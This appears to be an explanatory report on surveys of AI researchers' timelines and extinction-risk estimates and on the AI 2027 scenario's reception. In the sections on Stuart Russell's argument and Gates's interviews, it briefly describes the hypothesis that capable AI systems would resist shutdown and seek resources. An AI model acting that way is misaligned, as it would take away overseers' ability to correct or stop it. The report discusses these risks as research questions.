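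Extinction within 100 years can't be more probable than extinction at any point, because the second includes the first. The mean estimates were 14.4% for the 100-year question and 16.2% for the question with no time limit, which suggests that researchers placed about nine-tenths of the risk before 2123. With samples this size, the true share could be anywhere from three-quarters to all of it. A researcher who gives a lower number because the question covers less time may be just as worried.

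The second version shows that researchers' answers do not always follow this logic. Extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable either. Yet the mean was 3.2 points higher than for the first version, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in 200. Much smaller groups showed the same pattern in 2022, with means of 20.5% for the second version and 15.7% for the first. Mentioning loss of control may make extinction easier to imagine, or some people may have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans lost control. Naming a cause changed the answers more than adding a 100-year limit did.

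### How a time limit differs from a date in a warning

Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within 10 years, a 6% chance within 50 years and an 8% chance of ever doing so. If a survey asks her about the next 10 years and then the next 50, her answer rises from 1% to 6% without her changing her mind. A warning that transformative AI will arrive by 2029 might change her mind and raise her 10-year figure to, say, 3%, or it might have no effect because she doesn't believe it.

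A shorter time limit in a survey question can only lower a consistent person's answer, while an earlier date in a warning could raise or lower her sense of risk. Menon and Zhang could measure the date's effect because they varied the warning and kept the questions the same.

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults and estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Both questions apparently went to the same people, so the gap doesn't mean that distant dangers frighten people more. Still, reporting only the 50-year figure would make belief in the danger look more than twice as common as reporting only the 10-year figure.

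If everyone answered the poll consistently, the 22% who thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years include the 9% who thought it was that likely within 10. The remaining 13%, more than half of the people who took the risk seriously, did not think it was that likely within 10 years, so a warning of catastrophe within three years would probably have surprised them.

Rethink Priorities contrasts its results with those of a YouGov poll that set no time limit. In that poll, 17% called extinction from AI "very likely" and another 27% called it "somewhat likely". Some of those people may have been thinking of the very distant future. But YouGov also offered different answer options to a different sample, so the missing time limit may explain only part of the difference in results.

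Time limits also make it hard to compare individual researchers' estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within the next decade, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. These two figures may not conflict, since a constant 10% risk per decade adds up to 50% after about 66 years. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a condition as well as a time limit, putting the chance at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

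Respondents can also disagree widely when they are given the same time limit. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others considered it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

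### Two ways to ask when advanced AI will arrive

AI Impacts also asked researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defined as "unaided machines" doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It randomly assigned each respondent to one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

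Both versions measure the same beliefs, so a person with settled views should give matching answers. Suppose one researcher gets the fixed-probabilities version and answers 3, 15 and 50 years. A smooth curve through those answers gives about a 60% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Another researcher gets the fixed-years version and answers 10%, 30% and 60%. She gives only a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and her curve reaches 50% at about year 32. If the two researchers hold the same beliefs, the form of the question has halved the 20-year probability and roughly doubled the time until the chance of HLMI reaches 50%.

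Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 50%. That year was about 2040 (17 years away) for the 875 people given the fixed-probabilities version of the question, and about 2057 (34 years away) for the 837 given the fixed-years version. So whether researchers seemed to think HLMI was more likely than not by 2043 depended on how they were asked.

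This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That shift was probably real, because even the later of the two 2023 estimates was earlier than the combined 2022 estimate. But the combined 2023 date, 2047, is a compromise between two quite different answers. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues write that they don't know which version is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

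### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A different group of respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. This is odd, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job made up of those tasks.

Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They call it a framing effect to the extent that both questions describe the same event, but they mention several other differences. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon's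 work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

The preprint also suggests two possible misreadings. People may think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. They may also take full automation to mean that employers have replaced their workers, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the second mistake by describing the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

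The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years to reach human level in that area. This is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the one for full automation, though reaching human level in one field is a much smaller achievement than AI doing everything.

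### How firmly researchers hold their timelines

As a group, the researchers did not hold their timelines firmly, since asking for years instead of probabilities moved the average by 17 years. Many probably worked out an answer when they saw the question, which would fit the finding that only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive.

Researchers may still be less sensitive to wording than the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites work by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other improbable events. Grace and her colleagues suggest that researchers' expertise and training in mathematics may keep their answers from varying that much.

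The survey can't show how easily an individual would change her mind, because each person answered only one version of a question, and only once. The 7.6% who had thought hard about timing may give quite stable dates. A researcher may also be unsure about the middle of the range but not its near end, with no idea whether HLMI will arrive in 2045 or 2095 but certain that it won't arrive in 2029.

Researchers' combined forecast in 2023 still gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2027. Social judgment theory would suggest that people with such loosely held views would consider a wide range of dates, so fewer researchers may find an early date absurd than their 50% date implies. The reasons researchers give for doubting early dates are better evidence on that point than survey averages are.

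### Did risk estimates rise as timelines shortened?

AI Impacts ran its survey for a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved to 2042 and the one for full automation to 2098, narrowing the gap to 56 years.

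Several surveys make it possible to check whether researchers saw more risk as they came to expect HLMI sooner. The extinction figures below come from the version of the question that asks about "future AI advances" with no time limit.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 15.7% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 16.2% | 5% |
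| 2024 | 2042 | 18.3% | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years closer while the mean risk estimate barely changed. Only 149 people answered this version in 2022, so the true rise could have been as much as 4 percentage points. But on a separate question about the long-run effects of HLMI, which had many more respondents, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

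From 2023 to 2024, the date moved only 5 years closer, while the median risk estimate doubled from 5% to 10%. The doubling looks dramatic mainly because people answer in round numbers. About 47% of respondents across all three versions gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Once that share passed half, the median moved from one popular answer to another. The mean rose by about 2 points.

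Much happened in AI between the surveys, and different people took part each time, so these comparisons are not experiments. They do suggest that researchers can bring their timelines forward by more than a decade without becoming much more convinced that AI will cause extinction. Differences between researchers are far larger than any of these changes. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more.

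The press reports on the fourth survey combine the results for the three versions of the extinction question or give only those for the general one, so they don't show whether the 100-year limit lowered the answers again. The 2042 date comes from a sample that the survey team thinks probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues from which the sample was drawn. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

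### Important, but no more valuable to work on today

The 2023 survey came closest to asking about urgency when it asked about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a system pursuing a goal will often push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme, even if people care about it. He says a capable enough system will also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it finish its task. As Russell puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

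Of the 1,322 researchers who judged the argument's importance, 13% said it pointed to one of the most important problems in the field, 41% to a very important problem, and 32% to a moderately important one. The other 14% dismissed it. A majority (57%) thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI.

But most of the researchers did not see the problem as a priority for present work. AI Impacts reports that 31% considered working on it today more valuable than working on other problems in AI, 39% equally valuable and 30% less valuable. Researchers can evidently accept that a danger is serious and difficult without concluding that they should work on it now.

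Distance in time is one possible reason. A researcher who expects dangerous systems in 2060 might prefer to wait until she can study something that resembles them. She might also think that nobody yet knows how to make progress on the problem, or that her own field is just as valuable. The survey had no question about reasons. Still, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had.

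Researchers also rated other dangers as more worrying over the next thirty years. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83% thought the easier spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with wrongly set goals. This difference may not be due to timing, and the same is true of Hoes and Gilardi's similar result among Americans.

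The anonymised answers to the 2023 survey are public, so someone could check whether researchers who expected HLMI sooner were more likely to call Russell's problem valuable to work on today. A strong link would fit the urgency hypothesis, but it could also arise because researchers who already worried about AI were more willing to believe in early dates.

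## How machine learning researchers have responded to talk of advanced AI arriving soon

The AI Impacts surveys recorded the dates researchers gave but little about their reasons. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, asked about those reasons in 97 interviews in February and March 2022. According to the project's summary, *Interviews*, Gates randomly selected 92 of the interviewees from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations.

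Gates chose at random whom to email, but recalls that usually fewer than 5% replied, and that those who did tended to be "friendly, sociable people" with time to talk or an interest in the payment. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so people who already worried about advanced AI had no special reason to accept.

### Timelines before ChatGPT

Gates described the progress of deep learning since 2012, then asked whether AI would ever be general enough to work as a chief executive or a scientist, and if so when. The project's term for such systems is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an admittedly imprecise label. Gates gave money, talent and international competition as reasons for progress to continue, which may have nudged some people towards earlier dates, though Gates also mentioned that progress might reach a ceiling.

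At some point in the conversation, 75% said that AGI would arrive. They disagreed widely about when:

| Expected arrival | Share of those who expected AGI |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40% |
| In more than 200 years | 18% |
| Very uncertain, with a wide range | 28% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer. Fewer than a quarter of the 97 interviewees named a date before 2072. A warning about 2029 would probably have surprised most of the others, but the interviews don't show how many would have believed it, because the first row groups anyone who expected AGI in 2029 with anyone who expected it in 2070.

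Another 22% thought humanity would never develop AGI. Their most common reason was that they could not see it arising from current progress in AI.

### The argument from current systems' limits

A computational neuroscientist made a milder version of this argument in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of the anonymised transcripts. The interviewee thought AGI was possible but "50 plus years" away and very unlikely to come from existing methods.

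The interviewee said that the AI systems of 2022 "break down in very obvious places" when people use them outside the narrow tasks they were built for. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image recognition system give a bizarre answer, which suggests that it doesn't process images the way people do. The interviewee also thought researchers had put too much effort into beating each other's benchmark scores and too little into learning how their systems work, so they would not know how to restart progress if it stalled.

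Rapid progress does not refute this, the interviewee argued, because "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". A saturating function is one that levels off. A common example is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is when the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)), which has no ceiling. The percentage by which it falls short of that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. For example, when AI is 5% of the way to its ceiling, its progress is only 5% below the exponential, which would be hard to spot in noisy test scores. So neither forecasters nor sceptics can tell from past growth how high the ceiling is or whether it is close.

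The interviewee also said that each advance takes many steps, and any one of them could fail. As an invented example, if AGI needed ten more breakthroughs, each with an independent 90% chance, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This calculation is too pessimistic if researchers can go around an obstacle. A commenter on Gates's post about the transcripts argued that when one line of research gets stuck, progress normally comes from a side branch that doesn't have the same problem.

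Some of the evidence for the argument is out of date. In 2022, Gates's example of a surprisingly capable system was GPT-3, which could do "some math". By 2025, an OpenAI model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This doesn't weaken the logical point about ceilings, but a researcher who makes it today needs different examples of what AI can't do.

### Expecting AGI and accepting the risk arguments

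Gates also asked about two arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous, both similar to Stuart Russell's. The first is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second is that they will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down. Interviewees were split on both. According to *Interviews*, those who accepted either argument were quite likely to expect AGI, but those who expected AGI were only somewhat more likely than others to accept the arguments.

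This asymmetry can arise because more people expect AGI than accept the arguments, so it doesn't establish which belief came first. Suppose 75 of 100 researchers expect AGI, 55 accept an argument, and 47 do both. Then 85% of those who accept the argument expect AGI (47 of 55), but only 63% of those who expect AGI accept the argument (47 of 75). Among the 25 who don't expect AGI, 32% accept it.

Interviewees' acceptance of the arguments depended more clearly on whether they expected AGI at all than on when they expected it. Those who expected it within 50 years, or after more than 200, were more likely to accept the first argument than those in between. Those who expected it in 50 to 200 years were among the most likely to accept the second. The groups were small and their answers varied widely, but acceptance did not appear to fall steadily as the expected date got later.

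The computational neuroscientist thought advanced AI was a distant prospect but still accepted the danger. Asked about the first argument, this interviewee replied, "Oh, I completely agree." But when Gates asked about the next 50 years, the interviewee thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war much more likely than AI to make society collapse. The distant timeline had apparently lowered this person's estimate of the risk in the coming decades without weakening the belief that advanced AI would be dangerous.

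Timing was more closely related to whether people wanted to work on AI alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend). Those who expected AGI later were less interested, and everyone already doing such work expected AGI within 50 years. But only 55 people answered, and Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected AGI or the risk arguments.

These results don't show that giving a researcher an earlier date would make her more concerned. Worry could lead people to expect AGI sooner, or other differences between people could produce the link. For example, interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to expect AGI and to accept both arguments, though this is one of many correlations the project checked. Gates also asked people to judge the arguments by imagining an AI chief executive. Someone who thinks such a system is impossible may have called an argument invalid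 because she rejected the premise, and a new date would not change that.

The interviews seemed to affect the researchers who took part. Gates's team emailed 86 of them five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen also gave a date for it during the same interview. There was no control group, and "a lasting effect" could mean anything from new worry to a firmer rejection of the arguments. Still, an hour's conversation may affect researchers more than reading a paragraph that mentioned a year affected Menon and Zhang's participants.

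### Is AGI "too far away to be worth worrying about"?

Severin Field used 42 of Gates's interviews to write a survey about why experts disagree. The survey asked people how far they agreed with nine statements based on common objections and beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports answers from 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.)

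Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about 10% replied. The list also included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the survey. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Unlike Gates's invitation, Field's may have attracted people with strong views on AI safety, as Field acknowledges.

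For this survey, AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These were the answers to four of the statements, with averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
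| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first statement combines a forecast with a judgment about worry, so the 42% figure doesn't measure when researchers expect AGI. A researcher who expects AGI in 2060 and worries about it would disagree with the statement, and so would one who expects it in 2030 and is unworried for reasons other than distance. Field asked when people wanted AGI to be built, but not when they expected it.

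If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (42% + 77% − 100%). Perhaps these respondents wanted a few specialists to work on the problem even while AGI is distant, or were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity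 accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The safety researchers probably produced some of that correlation, since they knew the concepts well and were much more worried than everyone else. People may also have learned the concepts because they were worried.

### A small experiment with a near-future scenario

Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts, and asked for their views before and after. One was an excerpt from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* that contained a vivid scenario set in the near future. The others were Stuart Russell's explanation of alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

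Concern rose slightly, but Field could not establish that any of the texts had an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. In a simple comparison of two groups that small, a difference has to reach about d = 0.6 to be significant. The experiment was more sensitive than that because it asked people the same questions before and after, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts also differed in author, style and argument as well as timing, so even a large effect could not have been attributed to the near date.

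Field asked respondents what they found most implausible or problematic in the text they had read. One wrote, "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints," and added that anyone who extended Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. Another respondent compared the text's reasoning to that of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who based forecasts of human-level AI on the growth of computing power. Both comments were apparently about Aschenbrenner's essay.

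These respondents made the same point about ceilings as Gates's interviewee, and used it to criticize how the writer had reached the date. The disbelief hypothesis predicts this reaction from experts. But Field published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell how common the reaction was.

### What researchers inside and outside the AI companies expect

By 2025, some researchers thought extrapolation was the best evidence available. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI would automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement, a process that could become an "intelligence explosion". One participant from a leading AI company mentioned measurements by the nonprofit METR showing that AI could complete increasingly long tasks.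 "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar," the participant said, guessing that five more doublings in task length might bring AI to tasks that take a person 40 hours.

Most participants from the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to AI that does AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. They described different limits from those Gates's interviewee had stressed in 2022. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance and models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Fifteen of the 25 participants, including some optimists, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

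Company researchers reply from experience. One said that people inside the companies remember the objections of two and four years earlier, and that "they just turned out to be false". This is a reason to trust the next objection less, but it doesn't show that the objection is wrong. People also tend to forget failed predictions of rapid progress, and a professor of machine learning may remember more of them.

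Academics and company researchers also work in different cultures. A professor told Field and colleagues that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", and another participant said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". In the companies, managers encourage such discussions. Some participants said that researchers who expect fast progress tend to leave universities for the companies, while sceptics noted that the companies have investors to impress. Academics might therefore doubt early dates partly because the companies are usually the ones announcing them.

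Most of the participants who doubted explosive growth still saw a serious risk. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have done both. This sample is a poor guide to researchers in general, however. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looking for those who had written papers on self-improving AI, had participated in workshops, or were recommended by earlier interviewees or the team's own contacts.

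### The spread of views in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists who are willing to fill in regular surveys. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

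The median expert gave AGI, under a strict definition, an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2057. Reporting that "experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore makes their forecast sound several years earlier than it was. The strict definition also explains some of the difference from the most recent AI Impacts forecast, which gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042.

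The experts on this panel may have been too cautious about the near future. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. One benchmark of software tasks is limited evidence about AGI, but results like this make it harder to dismiss an early date by pointing to the limits of current AI.

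Academics and company researchers also now discuss fast progress together in public. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have spent much of their careers at universities, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The "what if" in the title doesn't commit any of them to a date. But a young academic who raises the idea now can cite some of the most respected people in the field, which should reduce the risk of seeming a crackpot.

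### Dates that sound ignorant and dates that sound out of date

Researchers could disbelieve a date because it seems too early or too late. In June 2022, in *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, Gates told an audience of computer scientists that respondents to an earlier survey had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within about 45 years of 2016, and described this as "coming soon". That date, 2061, is almost the same as the distant date in Menon and Zhang's experiment. A researcher who expects AI to take over most AI research within a few years might now think that anyone warning about 2061 had stopped following the field.

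The model that Huang and colleagues fitted to opinions about prison sentences shows how this could work. Suppose one researcher expects transformative AI in 2055 and another expects it in 2030. With the same invented weights as in the earlier AI example, these are the shares of each researcher's final estimate that would come from the message:

| Date in the message | Researcher who expects 2055 | Researcher who expects 2030 |
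|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2060 | 40% | 8% |

There is better evidence that researchers doubt near dates for advanced AI than that they doubt distant ones. Gates's interviewees, Field's respondents and the academics interviewed in 2025 all gave reasons for doubting that advanced AI would come soon, and a few of Field's respondents rejected a text that said it would. Nobody seems to have shown researchers a distant date and recorded whether they thought it was outdated. The closest evidence is indirect, such as a company researcher's remark to Field and colleagues that academics seemed "less clued in" than many politicians and members of the public.

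The two kinds of disbelief would probably also affect worry differently. A researcher who rejects a 2029 forecast because she thinks current methods can't produce AGI may reject the rest of the warning too, since a writer who is wrong about the technology could easily be wrong about its dangers. A researcher who rejects a 2060 forecast because she expects AGI by 2030 may lose respect for the writer, but she has no reason to become less worried about AI.

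## AI 2027 and the cost of naming an early date

*AI 2027* is the best-known warning with a near date. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published the scenario in April 2025, and 2027 is now less than three months away. People who worry about AI disagree about how much credibility they will lose if the year passes without the events the scenario describes, and about whether that risk was ever a good reason to avoid naming an early date.

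### What the scenario predicted and what its title suggested

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to speed up its own research. By April 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task the best human engineers can, but faster and more cheaply. China has stolen a copy. By the end of the year, AI has become superintelligent, with abilities far beyond those of humans.

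According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the content of *AI 2027* came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a more engaging style. Hundreds of people reviewed the text. *AI 2027* is a long story full of events, unlike Menon and Zhang's vignettes, so its reception can't show how readers would have responded to the date alone.

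Someone who saw only the title could easily infer that *AI 2027* predicted all this would happen in 2027. The website's summary, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, encouraged this reading by calling the scenario a "best guess". Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was more tentative and was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

When *AI 2027* was published, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland, two of its authors, thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, but he had moved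 it to 2028 by the time they published. Lifland's was 2031.

*AI 2027* did treat 2027 as the most likely single year, or mode, for AGI to arrive. The mode can come well before the median, because AGI can't arrive much sooner than a forecaster's early guess but could arrive decades later. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites a more recent forecast by Kokotajlo that peaks in 2028. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that AGI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2050.

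In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland defended the choice to write a specific story. He said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that working through a specific case is useful even if that case is unlikely. The team has less confidence in the later parts of the scenario, so it starts its role-playing exercises in April 2027, the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

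### How newspapers reported the date

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had misreported its forecasts. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Others compared their old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median, or attributed results based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo. These mistakes can make a modest revision look much larger than it was. Comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's January 2026 median of 2035 suggests a delay of eight years, but Lifland's median had moved by about three and a half years since publication, and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half.

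The authors accept some of the blame because they had not reported their old medians very prominently. However, *AI 2027* stressed their uncertainty several times, and they have since added a paragraph about it to the foreword. A caveat inside a long document evidently does little to inform people who see only its title or a headline about it.

### How the forecasts have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published that February. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule and that progress on the numerical ones was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. These are some of the comparisons:

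| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, but 7 of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first to stop that topic from dominating. The choice of baseline also matters. For example, the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 66% as fast as in the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error.

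In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, with about 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the team dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which progress had been slow. The team also reports clear misses. China has apparently not combined its AI projects into one national effort, and the survey used to track how prominent AI is in the public's mind shows no increase, which the team calls its biggest predictive error.

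Dividing the scenario's timeline by the actual pace of progress gives a new date. The start of 2027 was 21 months after AI 2027 was published. At 75% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 28, ending in August 2027. At 60%, they become 35, ending in early 2028. These dates match the team's own estimates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but in February the team expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates back.

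Their medians for AGI moved later during 2025 and then earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row is calculated from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which puts both medians about a year and a half earlier than in January. The team had included newer AI models and now estimated that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every 4 or 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. By August, the medians were slightly earlier still.

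FutureSearch, which had supplied more cautious forecasts for the original project, describes the same reversal in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). During 2025 the AI 2027 team drifted towards FutureSearch's position, but in early 2026 they "snapped back".

Since 2020, Kokotajlo's expected wait for advanced AI has shrunk from ten years to about three. In November 2020, he gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, and his median for AGI is now about 2029. Critics sometimes say that forecasters always place advanced AI just around the corner. This was a fair description of his forecasts in 2025, when his median slipped by more than three years in twelve months.

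### Should people who expect AGI soon say so?

Some people who take AI risk seriously think naming early dates will backfire. Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss those who named it and the wider community they belong to. He expects some of this to happen in 2027, because so many people have heard of the AI 2027 scenario and so many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction.

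A related proposal is to reconsider the whole approach if the world in 2028 still looks much as it does today. Its supporters argue that years of alarm exhaust people, and that frightened people can mistake their fear for evidence. Setting a date in advance would at least keep them from putting off that review indefinitely.

Others reply that 2028 is a poor deadline, since most people with short timelines think AGI will probably arrive after that. They also argue that anyone who expects AGI by 2027 should say so, because giving a later date to protect a reputation would mislead readers and leave them less time to prepare. Publishing the forecast, they add, lets others correct it if it is wrong.

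The sincerity argument works well for Kokotajlo in 2024, when his median was 2027, but less well for the title in April 2025, when his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A better defence of the title is that an event can be worth preparing for even if it probably won't happen. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She should act, but she also needs to know the probability, which the title *AI 2027* doesn't give.

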